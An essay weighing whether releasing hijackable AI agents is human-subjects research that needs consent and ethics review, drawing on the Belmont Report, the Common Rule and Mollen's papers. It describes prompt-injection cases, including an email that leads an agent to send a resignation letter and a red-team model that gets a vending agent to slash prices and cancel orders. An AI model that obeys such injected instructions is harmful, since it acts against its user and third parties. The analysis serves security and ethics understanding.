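# Is releasing AI agents with known weaknesses an experiment on users that requires consent?

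## AI agents with known weaknesses and the rules for research on people

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions for a user, such as browsing, sending email or running code. Several companies that sell agents to the public acknowledge that attackers can hijack them, and say they will use what happens in practice to make the agents safer. In medicine and psychology, anyone who tests something on people to learn from it normally has to explain the risks, get their agreement and submit the plan to an independent committee. People disagree about whether releasing a hijackable agent is similar enough to such a trial to require the same treatment, and much of the disagreement is about what "known", "experiment" and "consent" mean.

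### How attackers hijack an agent

ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI launched on 17 July 2025, is an example of these products. *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a model that works on its own virtual computer, where it clicks and types in a browser, runs code in a terminal, and uses "connectors" to access accounts such as Gmail. The user can also log it in to websites. If a user asks it to plan a Japanese breakfast for four and buy the ingredients, the agent searches, fills a basket and should ask for permission before it pays.

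To do any of this, the agent must read a lot of text written by strangers. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants an instruction in such text, and the agent obeys it as if it came from the user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a case from the company's own testing of the agent in its web browser. The attacker has no access to the user's accounts but sends the user an email containing an instruction to write a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. Later, the user asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent finds the email while working in the inbox, follows the instruction, and resigns on the user's behalf instead of writing the reply.

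*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this attack with an older one to explain why it works on capable models. Websites used to let visitors type text into a form, and the database behind the site would run that text as a command. Programmers learned to pass the text to the database in a way that prevents it from ever being executed, and attacks of this type are now rare. Developers can't separate text this way in a language model, because their instructions, the user's request and the stranger's email all reach the model as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and it predicts the next token from the whole sequence. They can train the model to give the user's words more weight, or mark the email as foreign material. Both measures make the model less likely to obey the attacker,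 but neither rules it out.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, put the point mathematically. A model turns text into vectors, that is, lists of numbers. Imagine an ideal observer who sees one of these vectors and must guess whether it came from trusted instructions or from untrusted text, each being equally likely beforehand. The lowest error rate the observer can reach is

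½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two populations of vectors lie, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they do not overlap at all. The error disappears only when TV is 1. At the model's input it cannot be 1, because a word like "you" or "should" gets the same vector whoever wrote it. Deeper in the network, where vectors absorb their context, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap and do not derive it, so the result is somewhat weaker than its title suggests. It also concerns perfection only. A model that fails once in a million attempts and a model that fails every other time both fall short of the guarantee.

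The theorem exempts some designs, among them systems in which a separate program outside the model decides which actions to allow. David C recommends safeguards of this sort, and says that an agent reading mail from strangers should have no more privileges than a stranger would. Such limits make the agent less useful. An agent that may not act on what an email says cannot handle much correspondence, since emails legitimately contain requests, approvals and changes of plan. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue informally that no fixed policy can stop every attack that misrepresents the situation without also blocking some honest requests. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) says that separating instructions from data is an open research problem and that separation would probably not be enough, because hostile data can distort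 what an agent does even when the agent follows no instruction contained in it. The claim that there is "no complete remedy" therefore needs a qualification that companies seldom add, namely that no complete remedy would leave the agent as useful as they want it to be.

### What OpenAI said, and three things it could know

On the day ChatGPT agent launched, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that he would describe it to his family as "cutting edge and experimental". He would not yet use it for high-stakes purposes or with many personal details, because OpenAI first needed a chance to "study and improve it in the wild". PC Gamer's *OpenAI just launched its new ChatGPT Agent* (2025) quotes these lines and his admission that the company "can't anticipate everything". Altman said OpenAI would warn users heavily and leave them free to take careful risks, in keeping with iterative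 deployment, which means releasing a product in stages and improving it based on real use. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns users not to trust ChatGPT agent* quotes another passage, in which he calls it "important to begin learning from contact with reality" and recommends giving an agent only the access a task requires.

OpenAI released the product to paying subscribers, some on the first day and others within the week. Its predecessor, Operator, had been labeled a "research preview", a term companies use for early releases they describe as experimental. OpenAI said on its launch page that the new agent's overall risk was higher, despite added safeguards, because it had more tools and would reach more people. The company asked users to weigh the tradeoffs when deciding what information to provide.

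Five months later, on 22 December 2025, OpenAI went further and wrote that prompt injection "is unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", much as nobody expects to abolish scams aimed at humans. David C had reached nearly the same conclusion two weeks earlier and added, as OpenAI's post did not, that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. The assessment has held up since. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Ariel Fogel, a researcher with the software-security organisation OWASP, was still calling prompt injection an "unresolved problem" in June 2026. The following month, four research teams compromised AI agents within ten days, including Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, according to *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026).

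Companies, then, seem to release these agents knowingly, though what they know varies. A company may know of a particular flaw, a failure rate, or only a class of attack that it cannot fully prevent.

A particular flaw is a vulnerability that someone has found and nobody has yet fixed. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a small example. OpenAI trained a model, GPT-Red, to find prompt injections and used it to attack an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red got the live agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order. When OpenAI published the episode, it had disclosed the flaws, but new safeguards were still being tested. During such an interval, the people responsible for the agent know what an attacker could do and could switch the agent off.

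A maker that knows its agent's failure rate knows how often attacks succeed, but not which ones will. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), a document on risks released with the product, reported that the model without its surrounding safeguards resisted between 67% and 99.5% of test injections, depending on the test. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's figures as of August 2026, roughly 3% to 4% of attacks hidden in outside content succeeded against its GPT-5.6 models. Nobody can identify the victims in advance from such numbers, but with enough users and attackers, a maker can be nearly sure that there will be some.

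The least specific kind of knowledge is that a whole class of attack has no complete remedy. It appears in both Altman's post and the December statement. It is also common knowledge, since the survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) finds that published defences reduce risk only partly and that none is a general solution. Any company that sells a current general-purpose agent therefore releases it knowingly in this sense, whether or not it has tested anything.

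The force of the objection "you should have waited" depends on what the company would have been waiting for. A patch for a particular flaw may take days or weeks, and a company that releases the agent without it owes some explanation. Waiting for a lower failure rate is reasonable up to a point, and the argument is then about how low the rate should be. A complete remedy may never come, so anyone who objects to release on this ground is objecting to the sale of such agents, or at least of agents with so much access.

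Disclosure also differs, because a company can tell users about a class of attack or publish a percentage, but it can hardly describe an unfixed flaw to users without also describing it to attackers. For this reason, OpenAI left the details of the attacks that outside testers found, and of the fixes, out of its system card. As a result, outsiders can tell from the public documents that OpenAI knew of the class and had measured a rate in July 2025, but not whether it also knew of particular flaws that remained unfixed on launch day.

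### Practice, research and the Common Rule

Altman's phrase "study and improve" comes close to the line between research and practice, which is basic to American research ethics. *The Belmont Report* (1979) drew that line. The national commission that wrote it, set up by Congress in 1974, looked back on the Nazi camp experiments and the Tuskegee syphilis study, in which researchers kept poor Black men in rural Alabama from effective treatment so as to continue observing their disease.

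The commission set out three principles. Respect for persons requires investigators to let people who can decide for themselves do so, with the information they need, and to protect people with diminished autonomy. Beneficence requires investigators to avoid harm, increase possible benefits and reduce possible harms. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who benefits from its results. In practice, these principles call for informed consent, the assessment of risks and benefits, and the fair selection of subjects, respectively.

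The rules for research on people apply only to activities that count as research. The Belmont Report defines practice as interventions designed solely to enhance the well-being of an individual patient or client, with a reasonable expectation of success. It defines research as an activity designed to test a hypothesis, permit conclusions and so contribute to "generalizable knowledge", which means theories, principles or statements of relationships that hold beyond the case being studied. Beauchamp and Saghai (2012), in *The historical foundations of the research-practice distinction in bioethics*, call this a "segregation model" because it treats research and practice as mutually exclusive. A single activity may still include both, and the report's general rule is that any activity with an element of research should be reviewed.

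In the same passage, the commission warns that a procedure is not research merely because it is "experimental" in the sense of new or untested. Altman's use of that adjective therefore does little to show that a release is research; the verb "study" is better evidence. But the commission adds that radically new procedures should be formally researched at an early stage to find out whether they are safe and effective. On that view, a company that released something radically new without studying it properly would be at fault even if the release did not count as research.

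It is uncertain how far this applies to software. A company selling one product to millions is not much like a clinician treating a patient, and a release driven partly by revenue fits the definition of practice ("solely to enhance the well-being" of the client) no better than it fits the definition of research. In a footnote, the commission declined to make policy for "social experimentation" because it thought the problems might differ substantially from those it had addressed, and it left the matter to a successor.

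The Common Rule is the binding federal regulation that protects people in research funded or conducted by the agencies that adopted it. It appears in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), and three of its definitions are relevant here.

*Research* is a systematic investigation, including testing and evaluation, "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". The word "designed" makes purpose part of the test, whether or not anyone learns from the activity. The regulation lists activities that it deems not to be research, including journalism and public health surveillance, but product development is not on the list. It also exempts some kinds of research from its requirements, including taste tests and consumer acceptance studies of wholesome food. That exemption would be unnecessary if commercial testing could never count as research.

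A *human subject* is a living individual about whom an investigator conducting research obtains information through intervention or interaction, and then uses or analyses it. A person also qualifies if the investigator obtains or uses identifiable private information about them. Intervention includes changes the investigator makes to a person's environment for research purposes. Because the definition depends on information rather than danger, it gives odd results for AI agents. A user whose sessions the company's researchers analyse might qualify. An executive who receives a forged letter of resignation would not qualify if nobody collects information about them, however much trouble the letter caused.

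Research poses *minimal risk* if the harm or discomfort expected from it is no more likely or severe than what people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations. Many of the rule's lighter procedures depend on this threshold.

The regulation covers research that a federal department or agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, if that agency has taken steps to adopt it. It ordinarily doesn't cover a company that studies its own customers at its own expense. Other regulations exist too. Marshall University's *What is human subject research?* notes, for example, that the Food and Drug Administration has parallel definitions of research and subject. But whether a regulation covers a study is only a legal question, and writers on AI have used the concepts without waiting for the law to apply them.

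In *Human Participants in AI Research*, McKee (2023), writing from Google DeepMind, adapts the Belmont principles to AI research. McKee adds accountability as a fourth principle because a corporation's commercial interests can conflict with its researchers' duties to participants, and because it usually has far more money, legal help and knowledge than the participants do. Among papers at two leading AI conferences between 2021 and 2023 that collected data from people, about 26% reported independent ethical review and 17.5% reported consent. These figures come from a language model's count of what the papers mentioned, so actual practice may have been better.

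### What consent contains and what a review board does

The Belmont Report divides informed consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness. It asks researchers to disclose more than doctors usually do, because a research subject is in essence a volunteer who takes on risk without needing to, and may want to know considerably more than a patient who needs care. Investigators must find out whether subjects have understood the information, and must take greater trouble as the risks become more serious; sometimes a written test is suitable. Voluntariness excludes threats and undue influence, such as an excessive reward. The report allows researchers to withhold some features of a study when disclosure would ruin it, but never information about risks in order to secure cooperation.

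The Common Rule lists the requirements for informed consent. The investigator must state that the study involves research and explain its purpose, expected duration and procedures, identifying any that are experimental. The investigator must also describe the reasonably foreseeable risks, the expected benefits, any appropriate alternatives, how far records will stay confidential, and whom to contact with questions or after an injury. If the risk is more than minimal, the investigator must explain whether compensation or treatment is available for injuries. Participation must be voluntary, and subjects may leave at any time without penalty. When appropriate, the investigator must also warn that there may be unforeseeable risks and promise to share significant new findings with subjects.

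The rules also cover how consent information is presented. A consent form must begin with a concise summary of the key information, and the whole form must help people understand why they might or might not want to take part. It may not make subjects appear to waive their legal rights or release the investigator from liability for negligence. A typical click-through software licence is far from meeting these requirements.

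An institutional review board (IRB) is the committee that must approve covered research before it starts, unless the research is exempt. It has at least five members, including a scientist, a nonscientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. Members may not review a project in which they have a conflicting interest. The board can approve a study, require changes or reject it, and the institution's officials cannot overrule a rejection. It can also suspend a study after unexpected serious harm to subjects.

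Before approving a study, an IRB must find that the researchers have minimised the risks, that the remaining risks are reasonable given the benefits and the importance of the knowledge to be gained, that the selection of subjects is equitable, and that the arrangements for consent and, where appropriate, safety monitoring are adequate. Under the regulation, it should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying that knowledge, such as effects on public policy. An IRB is therefore designed to protect the subjects of a given study, not to judge whether a technology is good for society.

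### Three questions in one

Asking whether releasing an AI agent with known weaknesses is an experiment that requires consent combines three questions: whether the release is an experiment, whether it requires the informed consent of the people it affects, and whether it requires independent review. Under the rules for research on people, answering the first question does not settle the other two, though people often argue as if it did.

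Under the Common Rule, an IRB may waive consent for research if, among other conditions, the risk is minimal, the study could not practicably be done otherwise, and the waiver does not harm the subjects' rights and welfare. Some research, such as taste tests of wholesome food, does not need full review. People may also be owed an informed choice outside research. The Belmont Report observes that malpractice law already required doctors to tell patients what a reasonable person would wish to know about ordinary care. A company might therefore show that it is not experimenting on its users and still have told them too little. Even if all its users had agreed with full understanding, that would not remove the case for review, because an IRB must find the risks reasonable whether or not subjects consent.

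## The view that such a release is an experiment on its users

Mary L. Gray, who works both in academia and at an industry research centre, complained in 2024 that people who use AI tools are often research subjects without knowing it. In Issues in Science and Technology's *A Human Rights Framework for AI Research Worthy of Public Trust*, Gray wrote that researchers model human behaviour from what people do with these tools and seldom ask them first. A user may be "a sort of lab rat", and researchers owe such people informed consent at the very least. Gray was concerned with data. An agent that attackers can hijack adds a more direct danger, since it may send email or spend money in the user's name, and the case for research duties looks correspondingly stronger. It has four premises:

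1. When the maker releases the agent, it does not know how the agent will fail among real users and real attackers.
2. The release exposes people to those failures.
3. The maker records what happens in order to learn from it.
4. Anyone who exposes people to risk for the sake of learning owes them informed consent and independent review.

It seems to follow that the maker owes its users both. Most of the support for these premises comes from Joost Mollen, an ethicist of technology at Delft University of Technology. His examples are mainly self-driving cars, predictive policing, social media and chatbots, so this argument extends his work to hijackable agents.

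The argument has a gap, because the third premise is about why the maker keeps records, while the fourth is about why it exposes people to risk. A shop may install cameras to study its customers without having opened in order to study them. The argument works only if learning is among the maker's reasons for the release itself. Altman's stated wish to study ChatGPT agent "in the wild" is some evidence that it was in that case. The argument would not apply to a company that released an agent purely for revenue and happened to keep logs.

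### What a company cannot learn in the laboratory

Mollen (2025), in *LLMs beyond the lab*, explains why developers remain uncertain however much they test. Benchmarks, the standardised tests that developers run on models, may cover only capabilities that testers already know about, and their results may not carry over to the places where people use the model. A test of "safety" or "fairness" may not measure what those words mean. Some effects, such as lost jobs, appear only in society, so testing the model cannot measure them.

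Tests for prompt injection clearly have the first two limits. They use known attacks, while real attackers invent new ones. OpenAI's own figures for how well ChatGPT agent's model resists prompt injection varied widely from test to test, and nobody can predict from them how the agent will fare in a particular person's inbox.

Experts can pool their judgements about what a technology will do, but people use language models in settings too complex for confident prediction. Mollen connects this with the Collingridge dilemma, in which people have the most control over a technology when they know least about its effects, and have less control as they learn more. The dilemma is worse for language models because they are opaque even to their developers, and because larger models may show abilities that smaller ones lacked. Researchers dispute whether such "emergent" abilities are real or a product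 of how people measure them, but Mollen's point holds either way, because developers still have trouble knowing everything a model can do.

Mollen concludes that some knowledge is available only through real-world research, which means testing a technology where people would use it, without laboratory controls. The British education department, for example, tested whether ChatGPT could help officials summarise and compare training plans, and the US Department of Defense compared five models on tasks such as finding internal information. Such trials can show which model suits a job and what rules its users need. If they are small and closely watched, they can also reveal harm while it is still easy to correct, a point Mollen takes from the philosopher Ibo van de Poel. The release of ChatGPT agent offered much less opportunity to catch harm early, because OpenAI made it available to paying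 subscribers within a week.

Companies that practise iterative deployment agree with most of this. Altman's phrase about "learning from contact with reality" is a short version of Mollen's case for real-world research. The more firmly a company insists that it can learn how its agent behaves only by releasing it, the harder it is to deny that the company is uncertain and means to learn. Its remaining option is to dispute that these facts create a duty.

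### Exposure and the intention to learn

Exposure is the easiest premise to establish, although it matters who counts as exposed. *Prototype Ethics* (Mollen 2025), a doctoral dissertation that builds on both papers, defines a person as involved in an experiment if it influences them or their surroundings, whether or not the researchers intended it. Its main example is Elaine Herzberg, who was crossing a road near Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 when an experimental Uber car struck and killed her. The car's software failed to identify her as something it might hit, the human monitor was looking at a phone, and neither Uber nor the state had told the public about the test. Under this definition, unlike the Common Rule's, the chief executive who receives a forged resignation letter is involved whether or not anyone collects information about them.

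Mollen counts something as research if somebody explicitly intends to learn about a technology by trying it outside controlled conditions. This definition doesn't require a control group or a hypothesis, so a company cannot show that a release is not research by pointing out that it lacked them. Mollen also sets aside the broader idea that society experiments whenever it adopts a new technology, which critics say stretches the word "experiment" too far. The narrower definition is easier to defend, but it makes a release's status as research depend on what the maker intends.

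Mollen's definition is still wider than the Common Rule's, which requires that research be designed to produce generalizable knowledge. Mollen accepts that much real-world research yields local, trial-and-error knowledge instead. A company that studies attacks on its own agent in order to patch it might therefore be doing research under Mollen's definition but not under the regulation's. The argument is moral, and it needs a reason to extend the duties beyond the legal definition.

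Part of the reason is what the dissertation calls "coupling". If the police test a crowd-control technology in a nightlife street, people can no longer visit the street without being research subjects. Mollen thinks this is more troubling when the thing people would have to give up to avoid the test is important, when the test is dangerous, and when they have no say in the arrangement.

The coupling seems fairly mild for the user of an agent. Mollen contrasts the nightlife street with a road that has always charged a toll, where drivers never had a free version to lose. Someone who turns on an agent in a browser is in much the same position, since there was no earlier, safer version and they can still browse by hand. People who write to that user are closer to the visitors in the nightlife street. They could once send an email without an experimental agent reading it and perhaps acting on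 it, and they may not know that this has changed.

### Four reasons to exempt companies

Most academics who study people must already obtain consent and undergo ethics review. Mollen (2024), in *Towards a research ethics of real-world experimentation with emerging technology*, argues that companies and public bodies should have to do the same unless some relevant difference justifies exempting them. Mollen means rules that outsiders impose, that researchers must follow, and that can stop a study, so a company's own ethics committee would not be enough. The paper examines four possible differences.

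One possible reason for exempting some research from regulation is that it might be less dangerous. Mollen replies by citing the Uber death, Dutch police experiments in predictive policing that Amnesty International condemned as violating human rights, and Uber's experiments on its own drivers, which changed how much control they felt over their work. Regulated and unregulated research can each be risky or harmless, so the legal boundary does not separate dangerous research from safe research. Mollen acknowledges that this does not show that unregulated research is more dangerous on the whole, or that regulation would have prevented these harms, and that there is little evidence on either point. A company could still propose a different boundary, under which only risky research needs review, and argue that its agent falls on the safe side.

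The setting does not justify the exemption either, since academics and companies both work in streets, homes and online. A setting can change what researchers owe people, but it does not remove their duties. Some writers hold that studying behaviour in public does not require consent, yet even they expect researchers to respect people's rights and take precautions.

Mollen argues that a commercial goal does not exempt companies from the duties of researchers either. Academics sometimes do research for economic purposes, and companies sometimes try to solve social problems or satisfy their curiosity. A particular goal may be important enough to override a particular duty, but that has to be argued case by case. This reply works well against the claim that commerce as such is exempt. It works less well against a company that says its goal was to sell a useful product and that learning was incidental,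 because that company is denying that it did research.

The last candidate is professional role, about which Mollen writes "I am not sure". Doctors and lawyers have special duties because of their professions, and perhaps university scientists do too. A duty to protect public trust in science would not clearly set scientists apart from companies, because nobody has shown that ethics rules produce that trust, and companies also need people to trust their research. A duty to the public that pays them may not set them apart either, because public bodies often run policy experiments without such rules, and companies that test on the public benefit from roads and other things that taxpayers maintain.

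Mollen also objects to letting professions set their own duties, because the heaviest duties would then fall on those most willing to accept them. Medical researchers did not readily accept ethics codes at first. But Mollen calls the point "somewhat inconclusive" and says more work is needed to base researchers' duties primarily on what they do and secondarily on who employs them.

This argument has two limits that matter for AI agents. It compares one kind of research with another, so it can extend duties to a release only if the premises about uncertainty and learning have already shown that the release is research. It also works by elimination, and Mollen acknowledges in the dissertation that the list of candidates is not exhaustive. Another candidate is that customers want the product. Someone who buys an agent expecting it to do their shopping is not much like the volunteer in the Belmont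 Report.

### Evasion, and the option of lowering the standard

Because the question about professional roles remains open, Mollen adds an argument that does not depend on it. Universities, companies and governments often do research together, and the rules that apply usually depend on the institution and its funding. If a university's review board would not let its researchers collect certain data, a company in the partnership can collect it and pass it to them as "existing" data, which may need no review. Mollen calls arranging work to exploit such a gap between rules "research ethics regulatory arbitrage". The example is Facebook's study of emotional contagion, in which Cornell University's board judged that no review was necessary because Facebook had already collected the data. Mollen does not accuse the Cornell researchers of evading review on purpose, but says others could do so deliberately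 in the same way.

Something similar could happen with agents. A university team would have trouble getting approval to watch real attackers hijack the accounts of unsuspecting people, but a company could release an agent, log the attacks and share the logs with the team. This is a good reason to close the gap for joint projects. It is a weaker argument against a company that releases its own product and studies it alone, because that company's research was never subject to a board's review.

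One objection to both of Mollen's arguments is that they call only for equal treatment, which society could achieve as easily by exempting academics from consent and review requirements as by imposing them on companies. Mollen admits that the arguments "can swing in two ways" and quotes the legal scholar James Grimmelmann, who wrote in 2015 that if corporate experiments on social media need no consent or oversight, "we should be having a conversation about exempting academics, too." Mollen replies briefly that the case for raising the lower standard is stronger, but says that making it is beyond the paper's scope and refers readers to a 2011 article by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. The dissertation repeats this reply without developing it.

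The evasion argument does not settle the direction. Mollen says that evasion harms the people the rules are meant to protect, but this assumes that the rules do protect them, and Mollen has conceded that the evidence for this is thin. If review boards prevented little harm, people would lose little when researchers avoided review.

On Mollen's premises, the case for requiring consent is stronger than the case for requiring independent review. The Belmont Report bases informed consent mainly on respect for persons, which does not depend on whether consent forms reduce injuries. Someone who thinks it wrong to use people for research without asking them therefore has a reason to raise the standard for companies, whatever the evidence on safety turns out to be. The case for independent review depends more on its results.

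### What research duties would demand

Mollen also uses four common principles of research ethics to sort the difficulties with real-world research on language models. Mollen does not defend the principles or conclude that such research is always wrong.

*Non-maleficence* is the duty not to cause harm. Outside the laboratory, researchers struggle to predict harm, contain it, or identify who has suffered it, and they cannot compensate people they have not identified. Mollen also doubts that what researchers learn will lead to repairs, because a language model cannot be redesigned to fix a single fault the way a toaster can, and an organisation that only pays for access to a model cannot change it. This doubt applies more to businesses that build on another company's model than to OpenAI, which can retrain its models and add safeguards. But even OpenAI does not expect to eliminate prompt injection,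 so what it learns from its users can make attacks rarer but not end them.

*Beneficence* requires research to do some good. Mollen worries that private companies increasingly decide what there is to learn about AI, and that they may prefer research that is soon profitable to research that society needs. For agents, part of the worry is that companies have both commercial and security reasons to keep secret some of what they know about how attacks succeed, although this knowledge would help every maker and user.

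*Respect for autonomy* requires that people know they are part of research and can refuse. Altman's public warnings are better than silence, but Mollen asks how anyone can refuse a system being tested at their workplace or in a government office, and what control people have over their data afterwards. An employee whose company adopts an agent may have no real choice, even after reading every warning.

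*Distributive justice* concerns who bears the risks and who benefits. Mollen fears that researchers will go where oversight is weakest, or expose vulnerable people without knowing they are there. ChatGPT agent's launch does not fit the first fear well, since OpenAI began with paying subscribers, who bear much of the risk but also benefit. The unfairness is to third parties, who share the risk and may not benefit.

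Because of these difficulties, Mollen's position in the dissertation is more moderate than the four premises suggest. Mollen argues that real-world research needs outside governance, but that society cannot simply apply the existing rules to it. Consent, debriefing, compensation and the right to withdraw all assume that researchers know who their subjects are, and on a public street they often do not. Researchers could redesign their studies to identify everyone, but might then lose the realism they wanted, so Mollen would prefer new rules.

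This "identification problem" is less serious online, where a company can control which accounts take part in a test. The maker of an agent knows its account holders and can show each of them a consent form. Mollen quotes the political scientists Rose McDermott and Peter Hatemi: "If one can manipulate millions, then one can consent millions." But the maker has no list of the people its users write to, so getting their consent in advance is close to impossible. Research duties would have to protect them mostly through review.

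### A browser agent with a known weakness

The agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser is a useful test of the four premises. OpenAI cannot foresee every attack, the agent reads pages and emails from strangers while it has access to the user's accounts, and the company's policy is to improve its products by watching them in use. The factual premises therefore look sound. But OpenAI knew of a weakness, which affects the premises in different ways.

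Suppose OpenAI had released the agent knowing that one particular email would make it send a forged resignation. (Nothing public shows that it did.) The company would already have known that the attack works, so the harm to a user who lost a job would have added nothing to anyone's knowledge, except perhaps about how often criminals try it. For that flaw, the premise about uncertainty is weak, but the premise about exposure is stronger than before, because the company would have foreseen the harm in detail and released the agent anyway.

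A company that knows how often its agent fails may still have much to learn. Doctors running a drug trial may know that one patient in fifty will develop a rash, but the trial is still an experiment because they don't know the drug's other effects. Similarly, a company may know how often test attacks succeed but not which attacks criminals will choose, how they will adapt, or what damage they will do. It may have to release the agent to find out, and the argument that the release is an experiment applies best to this case.

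If the company knows only that the class of attack has no complete fix, it has the most left to learn, and it deliberately exposes users only in a general sense.

The first case, the unfixed flaw, shows a problem with relying on the word "experiment". A review board would almost certainly reject a study that left a known and fixable danger in place, because the researchers would not have minimised the risk and would learn hardly anything. But a release that has less to teach the company also resembles research less, which weakens the claim that it needed a board's approval. A company could therefore escape research duties by knowing more about the harm it was about to cause, even though its conduct would be worse than that of a company that was honestly uncertain. The objection to its conduct would have to come from outside research ethics, for example from the ordinary duty not to sell people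 something dangerous without fixing it or telling them.

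## The view that such a release is an ordinary product launch

A company that sells a kettle knowing that its lid comes loose is liable for the burns, and no court has to decide first whether the sale was an experiment. Under product law, a maker's knowledge of a danger counts against it, whereas research ethics applies less to a company the more precisely it knew the danger.

People who regard the release of an agent as a product launch hold that OpenAI sold a useful tool with a known hazard to adults who wanted it, told them about the hazard, and monitored the tool in use to repair it. Makers of cars and lawnmowers do much the same. Someone who holds this view can still think that the agent is dangerous and that the company owes its users a good deal. But on this view the company owes what any seller owes, which is a reasonable design, an honest warning, prompt repairs and compensation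 for harm.

### The definition of research, phrase by phrase

The Common Rule does not bind most companies, but organisations can adopt it voluntarily. According to *Background of Human Subjects Research*, a training lesson from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), many research institutions apply it to all their studies of people, regardless of who funds them. It is therefore worth checking whether an agent release meets the rule's definition of research, even where the rule has no legal force.

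Millersville University's *Does my project meet the Federal definition of research?* describes a "systematic investigation" as having a methodical plan, a well-defined question that draws on theory and earlier findings, and a complete description of how the data will be collected. This is one university's demanding reading of the term. A company that switches on an agent and waits for complaints does not meet this standard, but one that decides in advance which attacks to look for, logs sessions and calculates a success rate every month probably does.

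Iowa State University's *Summary of 2018 Common Rule Changes to Research definition* (2019) reproduces the rule that public health surveillance is deemed not to be research. The exclusion covers only surveillance that a public health authority carries out, supports, requests, requires or authorises. The company might compare its monitoring with such surveillance, but the exclusion wouldn't apply, because no public health authority is involved when a company reads its own logs.

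The words "designed to" in the definition of research concern purpose. In its guidance on hospitals that try to improve their care, HHS explains that an intention to publish does not make a project research, because people publish descriptions of all sorts of activities that may interest others. On this reasoning, OpenAI's publication of system cards and accounts of attacks does not by itself make its releases research. Bowdoin College quotes the federal research-protection office as saying that failing to publish does not make an activity non-research either, so a company can't escape the definition by keeping its findings secret.

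A better test is whether the company would have released the same agent to the same people at the same time even if it could not log anything. If so, the wish to learn from users did not shape the release. Altman's remark about studying ChatGPT agent "in the wild" could describe a reason for the launch or only what OpenAI planned to do afterwards, so it does not settle the question. The sale to paying subscribers suggests that revenue was at least one purpose.

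However, mixed purposes do not automatically help the company. HHS gives the example of a hospital that introduces an untested treatment both to improve care and to collect scientific evidence of how well it works. That project may count as research as well as quality improvement. It is the closest official analogue to an agent release, and it counts against the view that such a release is an ordinary product launch.

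The launch view is strongest on the question of "generalizable knowledge." HHS says that a hospital project limited to delivering care and measuring the provider's performance does not meet the definition of research, and Bowdoin College says the same of studies meant to improve one organisation's services. A company that logs an attack in order to block it next week is doing the software equivalent. The finding that a certain hidden sentence fools the August version of one model is very local knowledge.

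Security findings often apply beyond the product they came from. OpenAI's statement that nobody is likely ever to "solve" prompt injection is about a whole class of systems, including its competitors'. A finding about which attacks criminals prefer would be useful to every maker of AI agents. Published findings of this kind fit the definition, but private patches do not, even if both come from the same logs.

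### Separating the study from the sale

Even if analysing the logs is research, it does not follow that selling the agent is. Under the Common Rule, an IRB weighs only the risks that result from the research, not those of treatment that patients would have received anyway. If a company would have sold its agent without the study, hijacking is a risk of the sale, and the study adds only the privacy risk of researchers reading users' sessions. Users would then be owed a choice about their logs, which is roughly what Gray asked for, and product law would cover the risk of hijacking.

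This seems to me the launch view's strongest argument, and it has a clear limit.

A company may release an agent earlier than it otherwise would because it wants the data, or weaken a safeguard for some users to see what happens. In either case, users face additional danger because the company wanted to learn something, so that additional danger counts as a risk of the research.

Some writers on hospitals would exempt even more. *Accommodating quality and service improvement research within existing ethical principles* describes a proposal by Lynn and colleagues to exempt most improvement projects from research regulation, even if they aim at generalizable knowledge as well as better local care. They consider committee review costly, cumbersome and ineffective for such work, and would make oversight part of an organisation's own system of accountability. A software company could ask for the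 same treatment, but it would have to show that its system is comparable to that of a hospital, where staff have professional duties to the patients whose care they are improving.

*Ethical issues in pragmatic randomized controlled trials* reviews writing on trials that take place in ordinary care. Six of the seven articles it covers that discuss the distinction between research and practice reject it, partly because ordinary care can be riskier than research. The review instead bases the distinction on relationships and their duties, not on risk. A physician owes a patient loyalty, discretion and personal care, while a researcher stands in a different relationship to a participant. A software seller has neither relationship with its customers. This supports treating a sale as separate from both research and practice, but it also weakens the company's comparison of itself with a hospital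 improving its care.

### Whether the word "experiment" adds anything

Martin Peterson, a philosopher at Texas A&M University, objects to treating any new technology as an experiment. He is responding to van de Poel, whose *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015) calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience of operating it to assess its risks and benefits readily from that experience. By this definition, Google Glass was experimental, but a new bridge of a known design is not. According to Oxford University Press's summary of the chapter *Technology Assessments and Social Experiments*, the approach is attractive because it replaces a hard question, "Is this technology ethically acceptable?", with one that might be easier, "Is it an ethically acceptable social experiment?"

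Peterson criticises this exchange of one question for another, as van de Poel acknowledges at the start of his reply, *Why New Technologies Should be Conceived as Social Experiments* (2013). In *What is the Point of Thinking of New Technologies as Social Experiments?* (2017), Peterson also criticises three possible motives for the proposal. Mollen summarises the criticism as the claim that the social-experiment frame is "essentially irrelevant".

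Applied to AI agents, the objection is that calling a release an experiment does not make it easier to judge whether the release is acceptable. Suppose two people agree on how often attacks succeed, who gets hurt, what the company told its users and what better safeguards would cost, but one calls the release an experiment and the other calls it a launch. They have no factual disagreement, and both must still weigh the same harms, benefits and warnings.

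Peterson's objection is right about the word "experiment", but it is still useful to think of a release as one. Someone who does is likely to ask whether the release could have been smaller, who was monitoring it, and what result would have led the company to stop. People can ask the same questions about a product, but they often don't. The objection is strongest against anyone who moves directly from "this is an experiment" to "this requires consent".

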